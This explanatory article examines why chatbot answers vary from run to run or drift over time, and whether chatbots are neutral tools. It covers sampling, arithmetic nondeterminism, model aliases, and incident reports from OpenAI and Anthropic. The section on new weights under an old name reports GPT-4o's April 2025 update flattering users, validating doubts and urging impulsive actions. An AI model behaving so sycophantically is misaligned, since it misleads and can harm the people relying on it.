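# Do chatbot answers stay the same over time, and are chatbots neutral tools?

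## What do "drift" and "neutral tool" mean?

A chatbot is a computer program that answers typed questions in ordinary language. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Each runs on a large language model, a program trained on a very large amount of text. People ask chatbots about politics, among other subjects, which raises the questions of whether the political answers stay the same from month to month and whether a chatbot is a neutral tool. Drift is a lasting change in the answers a chatbot or model gives to the same prompts, whatever the cause. A prompt is the text someone sends to the model. "Neutral tool" is a less precise term, and people who use it may be making any of several claims.

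University of Pennsylvania researchers Metaxa and Engler (2026) give the example question "Am I eligible to vote in my state's primary election?" in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*. Suppose a voter asks the same chatbot this question in March and again in April. In March it answers yes, provided the voter has registered with the party, but in April it gives only a link to the state election office. Although the voter has changed nothing, the company may have altered something, or the state may have changed its rules. The April answer may also have been a fluke, and asking again a minute later might have brought back the March answer. Nobody can tell which of these happened from two answers alone.

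### The parts behind an answer

The chatbot computes its answer rather than looking it up in a file of finished answers. Software first cuts the question into tokens, which are short pieces of text. OpenAI estimates that an English token is about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, so the voter's ten words come to roughly thirteen tokens. The tokens then pass through the model, a neural network made of layers of simple, connected calculating units. Numbers called weights set the strength of each connection. The model uses the weights and the text so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete.

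Suppose the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 as the first token of the answer, and "That" (as in "That depends on your state") a probability of 0.3. Researchers often work with the logarithms of these numbers, called log probabilities, which are about −0.51 and −1.20 here. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the software always picks the most likely token, so the answer begins with "Yes". At higher settings, it sometimes picks "That", and the rest of the answer continues from that word.

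The weights come from training, which has two broad stages. In the first stage, pre-training, developers adjust the weights using huge collections of text until the model predicts the next word well. Anthropic says a model at this stage is not inherently good at answering questions. Given the voter's question, it might continue with another question, as if completing a leaflet for new voters.

Post-training is the training that follows, and it shapes how the model answers, its tone and what it refuses. A refusal is an answer in which the model declines all or part of a request, and post-training is one source of refusals. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes the main techniques. Developers may train the model further on a specific set of examples or use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's outputs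 and training rewards the kind they prefer. If those people preferred cautious answers to election questions, the model will give the voter more links and fewer verdicts.

In a chat product, the provider also places standing instructions, called the system prompt, before the user's message. Users don't normally see them. Anthropic's public page *System prompts* describes the ones in Claude's apps, where every conversation begins with a system prompt. The prompt supplies current information and encourages the model to discuss topics factually and objectively, and Anthropic revises it from time to time. Adding a one-sentence instruction to send election questions to official websites could produce the voter's April answer without any change to the weights. Users can inspect these instructions only in part, because Anthropic publishes one version of its core prompt, which applies to some chats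 with web search turned off, but not the versions for chats with web search turned on.

Safety filters are additional programs that check the text going into the model and the text coming out. Some block a message, and some rewrite the instructions before the model receives them. A filter that treats election questions as risky can stop an answer that the model would have given, and to the voter this looks the same as a refusal by the model.

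When a chatbot uses web search, the software finds pages and gives the model passages from them along with the question, and the model writes its answer from the combined text. If the state election office posted a new registration deadline in late March, a chatbot that repeated its March answer in April would be wrong.

Memory similarly lets the software carry a person's location, job, preferences and earlier chats from one conversation into the next. Two neighbours who ask about the primary on the same evening may get different answers because one once mentioned living in Ohio. When OpenAI introduced its GPT-5.5 Instant model, it described answers that draw on saved memories, past chats, files and a connected Gmail account. ChatGPT can show users which of these sources it used for an answer, but OpenAI cautions that the display may leave some out.

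The rest of the software controls how these parts work together. A router may send the question to one of several models. Other settings limit how long a reasoning model, one that writes out intermediate steps before it answers, may work on the problem. The context window limits how many tokens the model can take into account at once, so the software has to drop or condense something when a long conversation reaches that limit. Any of these choices can alter the reply, though none of them is part of the voter's question.

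### Chat products, endpoints and version names

The model is therefore only one part of what the voter uses. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. Under the EU AI Act, too, a model becomes an AI system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface.

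Programmers can also reach a model without the chat product, through an endpoint, an address where a provider serves the model to other software. A programmer who sends the voter's question to an endpoint supplies the system prompt, or leaves it out, and decides whether to turn on web search. Anthropic's revisions to the system prompt in its apps do not apply there. Researchers tend to like endpoints for this reason, and because they are easy to query thousands of times. But a result from an endpoint is good evidence about the model and only indirect evidence about the app on the voter's phone. Endpoints also do not always offer the controls a researcher would want. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, neither accepts a custom temperature nor returns log probabilities.

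A programmer must also name the model, using either a snapshot or an alias. A snapshot is a dated model version that the provider says will stay fixed. An alias is a name without a date, which the provider can point to a newer snapshot. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* page shows that the short name gpt-5.5 points by default to the snapshot gpt-5.5-2026-04-23. Another OpenAI name, chat-latest, is meant to follow the model in ChatGPT, and OpenAI updated the snapshot behind it on June 24, August 6 and October 7, 2026. A researcher who sent the voter's question to chat-latest all summer would have been questioning several different models.

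Model names do not work the same way everywhere. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that version, but the similar-looking claude-sonnet-4-6 is itself a fixed snapshot. Anthropic dropped the dates with that generation of models and calls the resulting confusion a common misconception. Google describes its "stable" models as ones that usually do not change, and it promises two weeks' notice by email before it swaps the model behind a "latest" alias. After Google deprecated the stable model gemini-3.5-flash, it began routing requests for that model to gemini-3.6-flash.

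A snapshot fixes only the model, and other software can affect the answers even at an endpoint. Anthropic keeps the weights constant for each model name but may update the request router, the safety classifiers (its filters) and the sampling logic, which picks the tokens. It acknowledges that these updates occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour.

### When a different answer counts as drift

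Run-to-run variation means differences between answers to the same prompt when nothing lasting has changed. The voter who asks twice in one minute and gets two wordings, or even two verdicts, is seeing run-to-run variation. Separating it from drift requires asking many times. If a researcher sends the primary question a hundred times on one day in March and counts 20 refusals, then does the same in April and counts 23, chance could easily account for the difference. If the April count is 70, and the May and June counts are about the same as April's, the chatbot has drifted. If daily records also show that the whole jump happened on April 9 and refusals stayed high afterward, the drift is a step change, meaning it happened abruptly on one date and then persisted.

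By definition, drift can have any cause and can make answers better or worse. A chatbot that starts giving the new registration deadline has drifted, and so has one that starts getting the deadline wrong.

When a provider publishes a new model under a new name, anyone can put the same questions to the old and new models, and the answers can differ without either model having drifted. But chat products also move users from one model to another without the users choosing to switch. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company removed its GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT on March 11, 2026, and conversations begun with those models continued automatically on newer ones. Someone who reopened an old chat the next day and repeated a question could find that the answer had permanently changed. In that case ChatGPT had drifted, although GPT-5.1 had not. Any claim about drift therefore has to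 specify whether it concerns the chatbot or the model.

It also needs a record, because nobody can go back and ask last month's chatbot a new question. Metaxa and Engler therefore call for longitudinal monitoring, which means asking the same questions at regular intervals and keeping the answers to detect changes.

### Three claims in "neutral tool"

The Trump administration's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) requires the language models that US federal agencies buy to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Someone who calls a chatbot a neutral tool may mean that its answers are stable, as a ruler gives the same length today and tomorrow. They may instead mean that its answers favour no side or, more strongly, that its maker's values play no part in what it does. These claims are independent, so evidence for or against one settles little about the others.

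Suppose that after the primary the voter asks whether the state should require photo identification at the polls. One chatbot gives the same reply every month for a year: four well-developed arguments in favour and a single weak one against. That chatbot is perfectly stable, and it has a political slant, which is a tendency of answers to favour one side of a political dispute, by a stated measure. (The measure here is a crude count of arguments. Better ones exist, and they do not always agree.)

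A chatbot might write equally good persuasive essays for either side of the photo-identification dispute in January, but decline to write one for either side by June. It would have drifted a long way, but it would have been even-handed in both months, because even-handedness means treating opposing political views with equal quality, engagement and willingness to help. A user might reasonably complain that the June version is less useful, but not that it is biased.

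The claim about the maker's values is the hardest to meet, and philosophers dispute whether any technology could meet it. A company that trains its model to present both sides of the photo-identification question has decided that both are worth presenting. It has presumably also decided that some other questions, such as who won the last presidential election, don't have two sides worth presenting. However sensible these decisions are, they remain the company's judgments, even if every resulting answer is balanced. Metaxa and Engler make this point with the companies' stated aims, which differ. Anthropic seeks political even-handedness, while OpenAI mainly pursues objectivity.

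The executive order mixes these claims. It forbids manipulating responses in favour of "ideological dogmas", which is a rule against slant. It also bars developers from intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs, unless the user prompted those judgments or can readily find out about them. This second rule concerns the maker's influence. A vendor may comply by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or evaluations, so a model can carry its maker's judgments and still meet this part of the order if the maker is open about them. The order does not address stability, so a model that passes in March need not give the same answers in April.

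## Why can an unchanged model answer the same question differently?

Answers can vary from run to run even when nobody has changed the weights, the system prompt or the filters. Much of this variation occurs because the software is designed to pick tokens partly at random. Some of it comes from the way servers do arithmetic, and remains when a programmer turns the randomness off.

### Deliberate randomness

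At each step the network computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. The software then converts the logits into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(z_i/T) / Σ exp(z_j/T)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, T is the temperature, and exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. The sum covers every token, so the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the answer to the voter's question can start with only two tokens, "Yes" with a logit of 2.0 and "That" with a logit of 1.3. At T = 1, exp(2.0) is 7.39 and exp(1.3) is 3.67, so the probability of "Yes" is 7.39/11.06, or 0.67. At T = 0.2, dividing the logits by T gives 10 and 6.5, and the probability of "Yes" rises to 0.97. In a hundred tries, "That" would start about 33 answers at T = 1 and about three at T = 0.2.

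With two tokens, the odds in favour of "Yes" are exp(0.7/T) to one. These odds grow without limit as T approaches zero, and at T = 0.05 they exceed a million to one. When T is exactly zero, the formula would divide by zero, so the software skips the formula and picks the token with the highest logit.

Providers have reason to keep some randomness. It makes creative writing more varied, although safety audits and software tests need answers that repeat exactly (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, *LLM-42*, 2026). The random numbers come from a generator that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called a seed, so a programmer can repeat the draws by fixing the seed. But a seed controls only the sampling, not numerical differences in the model's calculations (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026).

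Many programmers can no longer set the temperature to zero. GPT-6 Astra rejects custom temperatures, and the restriction predates that model. In *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a programmer who requested 0.2 got an error message that the model supports only the default of 1. According to the *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, which resells access to models, Claude 5 Sonnet ignores the setting. So does DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. In a test for *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), two requests to R1 at a nominal temperature of zero returned the same correct result by different derivations, and the amount of reasoning differed by about 13 percent.

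### Why temperature zero is not enough

When programmers set the temperature to zero, the same question should in theory always produce the same text. It often doesn't, partly because of how computers add numbers.

Computers store most fractional numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. This rounding can make a total depend on the order in which the numbers are added. If a machine keeps three digits, adding 4 to 1,230 gives 1,234, which rounds back to 1,230. Adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. But if the machine adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,230 plus 8 rounds to 1,240. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), an article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, Horace He added eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

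Language models commonly run in BF16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* that BF16 stores 1.00012 as exactly 1.

Something must still change the order of addition from one request to the next. Large models mostly run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations in parallel. A common explanation, a version of which Yuan and colleagues gave, is that the parallel calculations finish in an unpredictable order. Horace He disputed this by multiplying the same two large tables of numbers on a GPU a thousand times and getting results identical to the last bit. In his account, the GPU adds in a predictable order, but that order depends on how many requests the server is handling together.

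Servers group requests into batches because a GPU works more efficiently that way. The size of the batch depends on how many other people are asking questions at that moment. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect of batch size with a sum of four numbers, a, b, c and d. If the request is alone, the program splits the work to keep the whole chip busy. One processor adds a and b, another adds c and d, and the program combines the two results. In a batch of four requests, every processor has enough to do, so a single processor adds all four numbers from left to right. On the three-digit machine, 1,230, 4, 4 and 4 add up to 1,240 the first way and 1,230 the second. The number of other requests can therefore change the arithmetic behind the voter's answer, but nothing from those people's messages enters it.

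Like batching, reusing earlier calculations can change an answer. Many servers save the calculations for the opening part of a prompt and reuse them when another request begins with the same words. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) isolated this effect by sending requests one at a time, at temperature zero. Without reuse, every token repeated exactly. With reuse, a small Qwen model's output differed from the freshly computed version in 37 percent of multi-step tasks, and in 83 percent when its weights had been reduced from 16 bits to about four. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, identifies the number of GPUs that share the model as another source of different sums.

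Most of these rounding differences don't change the text a user sees. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran four small models on four kinds of chip, 50 times per setting, and recorded the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens at each step. About 90 percent of those probabilities changed by less than 0.01 percentage points, and roughly 1 percent changed by as much as five percentage points. The larger changes occurred when a token's probability was between 0.1 and 0.9.

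With two candidate tokens, the sampling formula makes their probabilities depend only on the gap between their logits. If rounding widens the gap by 0.1, a probability of 50 percent becomes 52.5 percent, whereas a probability of 99 percent becomes only 99.1 percent. Noise this small can reverse a near-tie but won't change a confident choice. Yuan and colleagues recorded one such reversal. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent. In another run with the same text up to that point, "have" led by 46.65 percent to 46.64 percent, which is enough to decide the token at temperature zero.

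Each chosen token then becomes part of the input for the next one, so the two answers diverge. Gond and colleagues had the model Llama-3.1-8B answer 350 requests one at a time, then again in changing batches. The first few hundred tokens typically matched exactly. After the first mismatch, another usually followed almost immediately.

### A thousand answers about Richard Feynman

The clearest demonstration is also in Thinking Machines Lab's article. He put the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature zero, and let each answer run to 1,000 tokens. He got 80 distinct texts, and the most common of them appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the statement that Feynman was born on May 11, 1918. At token 103, 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". (Both are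 correct, since Queens is part of New York City.)

He then replaced the addition routines with batch-invariant code, which adds the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were identical. This is strong evidence for his explanation, because the model, prompt and temperature were the same in both conditions.

The fix slows the server because it can no longer pick the fastest method for each batch. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after an improvement, or 62 percent longer than normal. Later the same month, the developers of SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, cut the average slowdown to about 34 percent, as LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports. Even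 so, they recommended the deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducible research.

Averages can understate how much SGLang's deterministic mode slows a server. When Gond and colleagues added one request that needed an exactly repeatable answer to ten that did not, SGLang had to run all eleven through the slower code, and output fell to 415 tokens a second, from 931 without that requirement. Newer methods cause much less slowdown. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) keep the fast routines but stop the server from switching between them as the batch changes. They measured delays per token of 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal figure, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM, another serving program. Their method guarantees repeatable answers only for one fixed combination of model, hardware and settings.

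Exact repetition is possible, but users can't assume it. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* lists its deterministic mode as off by default, and vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes the equivalent feature as in beta.

### How much do answers vary in practice?

In January 2026, Claire Nicholson of the company HelixScribe.AI published *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, a broader study of repeated answers (Nicholson, 2026). She uses "drift" to mean run-to-run variation. She tested two small, older models, GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's endpoint and Llama 3.1 8B on a local machine. The prompts asked for summaries, advice, a particular style, or text under light or strict constraints. She ran each prompt 20 or 30 times at temperatures of 0 and 0.7. She also tried rewording the prompts slightly and feeding the previous answer back in.

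Her main measure was the number of distinct texts divided by the number of runs. Her other measure was word overlap, the share of all the words in two answers that appear in both, averaged over every pair of answers.

| Model and prompt | Distinct texts per run, T = 0 | Distinct texts per run, T = 0.7 | Word overlap, T = 0 | Word overlap, T = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, same prompt | 0.24 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
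| GPT-4o mini, reworded | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o mini, answer fed back | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, same prompt | 0.09 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reworded | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, answer fed back | 0.10 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.63 |

At a temperature of 0.7, then, almost every run produced a new text. At zero, GPT-4o mini gave about seven distinct texts in 30 runs. That count doesn't establish how often two runs differ, so it doesn't support Nicholson's description of different output about a quarter of the time. If one text appeared 24 times and six others once each, two randomly chosen runs would differ 37 percent of the time. If the seven texts were about equally common, two runs would differ 89 percent of the time.

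The comparison between the models is also hard to interpret because one ran on a commercial service with unknown traffic, while the other ran alone with a fixed seed. The gap between them may come more from these deployment differences than from the models themselves. Results varied little between prompts, with a standard deviation below 0.05 in each condition.

Word overlap is the weaker measure, as Nicholson partly acknowledges. "You can vote in the primary" and "You cannot vote in the primary" share five of their seven distinct words, a score of 0.71. "Yes, the primary is open to you" agrees with the first sentence but scores only 0.30 against it. Nicholson also excluded refusals, which leaves a gap for political questions, where voters often notice whether a chatbot answers at all.

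Studies that check the content of answers usually find that it varies much less than the wording. Xin and colleagues changed only the load on a server while a Qwen model worked through 1,319 school maths problems at temperature zero. The text changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33. The figures for a larger Llama model were 484 and 16. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote between six and 11 versions of a program per experiment at temperature zero, all correct.

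Rounding differences matter more in long chains of reasoning. Yuan and colleagues ran a small reasoning model on a set of competition maths problems under 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. Its accuracy varied with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points, which fell to zero when they switched from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers. Unlike maths and code problems, a question about voter identification has many acceptable answers, and none of these experiments measured how often rounding alone would turn a balanced reply into a lopsided one.

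### Measuring ordinary variation first

The voter in the earlier example has a chatbot that opens with "Yes" 67 percent of the time and "That" otherwise. If the voter asks twice, the two answers will begin differently about 44 percent of the time, even though nothing has changed. Two differing screenshots from March and April are therefore almost worthless as evidence of drift, and two matching ones are no better as evidence of stability.

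Researchers need to measure how much answers vary within a month before they compare one month with another. This can be as simple as repeating a test. *MemCode* (2026) reports six runs of a 1,540-question test on GPT-4o mini, all at temperature zero, with scores within 0.84 percentage points of each other. A later half-point change between two single runs of that test would therefore be no reason to think the model had changed.

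The same reasoning applies to refusals, such as the 20 in 100 tries that the researcher counted in March. Chance typically moves such a count by about four, and the difference between two of them by about six, so a jump to 70 is far outside its range. (Statistical tests that use log probabilities can get more out of each request, where an endpoint returns them.)

This calculation treats the 100 tries as independent, which they may not be at temperature zero. Requests sent in one quiet minute may all be processed in batches of similar size, so their answers may match more often than usual. If the researcher repeats the test on a busy evening a month later, the change in traffic could look like a change in the model. Spreading the tries over different hours and days in both months reduces this risk.

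## What can change behind a chatbot when the user changes nothing?

A lasting change can start in the model's weights, in the servers that run it, or in the settings and instructions around it. The best-documented cases are from OpenAI and Anthropic, most of which the companies investigated after users complained. These cases are good evidence of how such changes happen, but they don't reliably show how often, because they leave out changes that nobody noticed or that a company never explained.

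### New weights under an old name

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI replaced the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT with a newly trained version of the same name. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a fault known as sycophancy. It also validated people's doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

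By Sunday, April 27, the company had concluded from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which was the quickest way to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days, so a researcher who tested ChatGPT on the first of every month would have missed it.

OpenAI first explained the failure on April 29, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, saying it had focused too much on short-term feedback. On May 2, it published a longer account that described the training. OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, which score responses for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The relative weights of these signals shape the finished model. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down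 ratings that people give in ChatGPT.

A made-up example shows why the weighting matters. Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan. A frank answer scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.3 on popularity, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 80 percent of the total, the frank answer scores higher overall, 0.78 to 0.66. If it counts for only half, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.75 to 0.60, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

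OpenAI believes that something like this happened. The update also included changes to the use of memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. The company thinks that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment. It did not publish an experiment that separated the effects of the changes, or a figure for how much more sycophantic the model had become.

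OpenAI's automated tests of the model's behaviour before the release generally looked good, but none of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. A trial with a small number of users also went well. OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so this one was likely to favour a model that had just been trained to earn a thumbs-up. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the test and trial results were positive, and later called that the wrong decision. It did not announce the update prominently, because it expected the effect to be subtle.

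OpenAI has continued to update models without renaming them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), published in August, gives separate safety scores for the original GPT-5.5 Instant and for its May and June updates. On deliberately difficult prompts about gore, the share of answers that stayed within OpenAI's policy rose from 60 percent in the original to 80 percent in May and 83 percent in June. On prompts about hate, it fell from 100 percent to 96.5 percent in June, a drop small enough that it might be due to chance. The tests ran without the safeguards that surround the model in ChatGPT, so changes to those safeguards cannot explain the differences.

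That same month, OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol for ordinary chats but left the earlier version running in Work and in Codex, its programming tool, according to *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026). Someone who asked "GPT-5.6 Sol" the same question in an ordinary chat and in Codex was therefore asking two different models. The update also replaced GPT-5.5 Instant, and that change was probably an improvement. In an internal test on financial, medical and legal prompts, responses with at least one factual error were 68 percent less common with the new Sol than with GPT-5.5 Instant.

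### Do models learn from each conversation?

Although user ratings helped make GPT-4o worse, the major chatbots' weights do not change with each chat. Computing an answer uses the weights without altering them.

Suppose the voter from the earlier example tells the chatbot that it has the registration deadline wrong. The correction can affect the rest of that conversation and, if the app has a memory feature, the voter's later chats. (A later section covers how memory and search affect political answers.) The correction doesn't change the model's weights, so a neighbour who asks about the deadline a minute later doesn't benefit from it.

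The correction can change the weights only if the company uses it to train a new version. OpenAI, for example, lists information that users provide or generate among the training data for GPT-5.6. Companies can also use ratings as a reward signal in training, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. One of OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy uses past conversations, stripped of identifying details, in which users had flagged an error.

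Conversations can therefore contribute to drift, but any resulting change to the weights reaches users only when the company releases a new version, perhaps months later. Even then, the new model may not give the voter the right deadline.

### Faults in the servers

A server can have the right model weights and still run them incorrectly. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes how this happened to Claude in August and September 2025.

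The largest fault was in routing. From August 5, Anthropic's software sent about 0.8 percent of requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a much longer context window, which produced lower-quality answers. On August 29, a routine change in how the company spread requests across its machines made the problem worse. In the worst hour, on August 31, the wrong servers received 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. Anthropic deployed a fix on September 4 and had extended it across its own service by September 16.

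The problem affected users very unevenly. About 30 percent of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Follow-up messages tended to return to the same server, so one user could get several poor answers in a row while a colleague noticed nothing. The misrouted share of Sonnet 4 messages peaked at 0.18 percent on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004 percent on Google's.

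A fault of this size is hard to catch by asking the chatbot questions. A researcher who sent the primary-election question 100 times in mid-August, each time in a separate conversation, would have had about a 55 percent chance of reaching a wrong server at least once.

Another fault began on August 25, when a change to the settings on some servers gave high probabilities to tokens that should have been rare. A few people who wrote in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the replies. Anthropic reversed the change on September 2.

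The remaining bug involved the number formats described in the previous section. In December 2024, engineers had found that Claude occasionally dropped its most probable token at temperature zero. Some operations used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so they could rank different tokens first. The engineers added a workaround, then removed it on August 26, 2025, believing they had fixed the underlying problem. But the workaround had also been hiding a flaw in a fast routine for finding the most probable tokens. Without the workaround, the routine sometimes returned completely wrong results, though only for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

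This bug could remove the most likely word even when it was a clear favourite, while ordinary rounding differences mostly matter when two words are almost equally likely. If the bug removed "Yes" when it had a probability of 0.97, the answer could not begin with "Yes". Anthropic confirmed the bug in Claude Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change there on September 4. It suspected that the bug had also affected Opus 3 and Sonnet 4, but could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4.

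Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic did not start investigating until late that month. It had not been able to tell these complaints from the usual criticism. Its own tests had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Engineers also could not read most of the conversations that had gone wrong, because of privacy rules.

Some users suspected that Anthropic was saving money by serving a worse model. Anthropic denied this in a first notice and again in the full report. The software developer Simon Willison, discussing the first notice on September 9, noted that the timing was unlucky because OpenAI's GPT-5 was becoming a serious rival for writing code (Willison, 2025). The technical detail makes the bugs a credible explanation, but outsiders cannot check the denial itself.

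OpenAI carried out a similar investigation after complaints about Codex in the autumn of 2025. In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, Tibo and the Codex team (2025) reported that they had found no single large cause. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and they removed it. A bug in token selection, which could make the model switch languages mid-sentence, had affected fewer than 0.25 percent of sessions.

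They also found that results got worse each time the software replaced a long conversation with a summary to free up space, and that a growing share of sessions included these summaries. Some of the apparent decline may therefore have come from changes in how people used Codex. This is a reason to study drift with fixed questions rather than counts of complaints.

### Changed settings, lost reasoning and a new instruction

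In the spring of 2026, Claude Code got worse again, this time with no change to the model's weights and no server faults. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on April 23, traced the decline to three changes in the software around the model. None of them affected Anthropic's endpoints, so a researcher who tested Claude there would not have detected the decline.

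**Lower reasoning effort.** On March 4, Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code from high to medium, because long reasoning sometimes made the program look frozen. In its internal tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks. A notice in the program explained the change, and users could switch back, but most kept the default. After further complaints, Anthropic restored high effort on April 7.

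The company wrote in the same report that it never intentionally degrades its models. That is defensible if "model" means the weights. But the company had knowingly accepted somewhat weaker answers in exchange for speed, and for a programmer who missed the notice, the effect was the same as using a weaker model.

OpenAI changed the reasoning effort of GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, soon after its release. A user pointed out that the model's reasoning budget had dropped since launch day. Tibo of OpenAI replied that engineers had varied the effort in experiments to find out why Sol was using up subscribers' allowances faster than intended, and that they had since undone the changes. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the reply in *Better Call Sol The Workhorse*, adds that Sol reasoned one level harder than its setting indicated for its first few days, so some early benchmark scores may need adjusting.

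**Deleted reasoning.** Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that Claude has a record of why it made each edit. On March 26, Anthropic introduced a change meant to make it cheaper to resume a session after an hour's break, by deleting the old reasoning once. A bug made the software delete it at every turn for the rest of the session, keeping only the most recent block. Claude became forgetful, repeated itself and made odd choices. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause, partly because two unrelated experiments had hidden the bug from its staff, and fixed it on April 10.

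Anthropic gave no figure for the harm, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives a rough idea of what losing reasoning can do. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 percent on a set of puzzle games when the test software discarded its reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages as the record grew. The same model scored 38.3 percent when the software kept its reasoning and summarised old messages. These figures can't be applied to Claude Code, because the experiment changed both settings together and tested puzzle games rather than programming, but they show that changing only the software around a model can nearly triple its score.

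**A brevity instruction.** On April 16, when it released its new model Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited Claude to 25 words between actions, such as opening a file, and to 100 words in a final answer unless the task required more. Anthropic had tested the line internally for several weeks and found no harm. When complaints continued, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. Scores on one test were 3 percent lower with the instruction, for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. That is the worst result Anthropic disclosed, so the average effect may have been smaller. The company withdrew the line on April 20. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* mentions a Reddit user who reported finding brevity instructions in the prompt after that date.

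Instructions about a chatbot's style can also go too far in ordinary chat. In December 2026, *ChatGPT didn't want to address users by name* (Keverenge, 2026) reported complaints that ChatGPT no longer used people's names unless they asked it to. OpenAI admitted it had overcorrected when it instructed an earlier model to use names less often, and began rolling out a fix. System prompts can change political answers too, as happened with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI.

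### Why separate changes looked like one decline

Anthropic's dates give the following calendar for Claude Code in 2026.

| Period | Known problems |
|---|---|
| March 4 to March 25 | Lower default effort |
| March 26 to April 6 | Lower default effort, deleted reasoning |
| April 7 to April 9 | Deleted reasoning |
| April 10 to April 15 | None |
| April 16 to April 19 | Brevity instruction |

The March 4 change did not affect programmers who had switched back to high effort, and the deletion bug did not affect those who never left a session idle for an hour. Idle sessions were normal for some people, though Anthropic described them as a corner case. Willison (2026) had 11 of them open when he read the report, and estimated that he prompted more in such sessions than in fresh ones.

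On April 1, one user could have correctly reported shallow reasoning, another forgetfulness, and a third no problem at all. Together, such reports looked like a single, patchy decline that lasted almost seven weeks, although no one problem lasted longer than five weeks. Anthropic had been investigating complaints since early March, but at first it did not reproduce the faults in its tests or its own use of the product.

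The timing of complaints was also a poor guide. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, reported on the anger on April 14, in the middle of the one stretch with no known problem. Complaints may lag behind their causes. The April 10 repair came in a new version of the program, so people who had not updated may still have had the bug. There may also have been another fault that nobody identified. Some customers suspected this, and Fortune (2026) quoted one who appreciated the report but did not trust that it covered everything.

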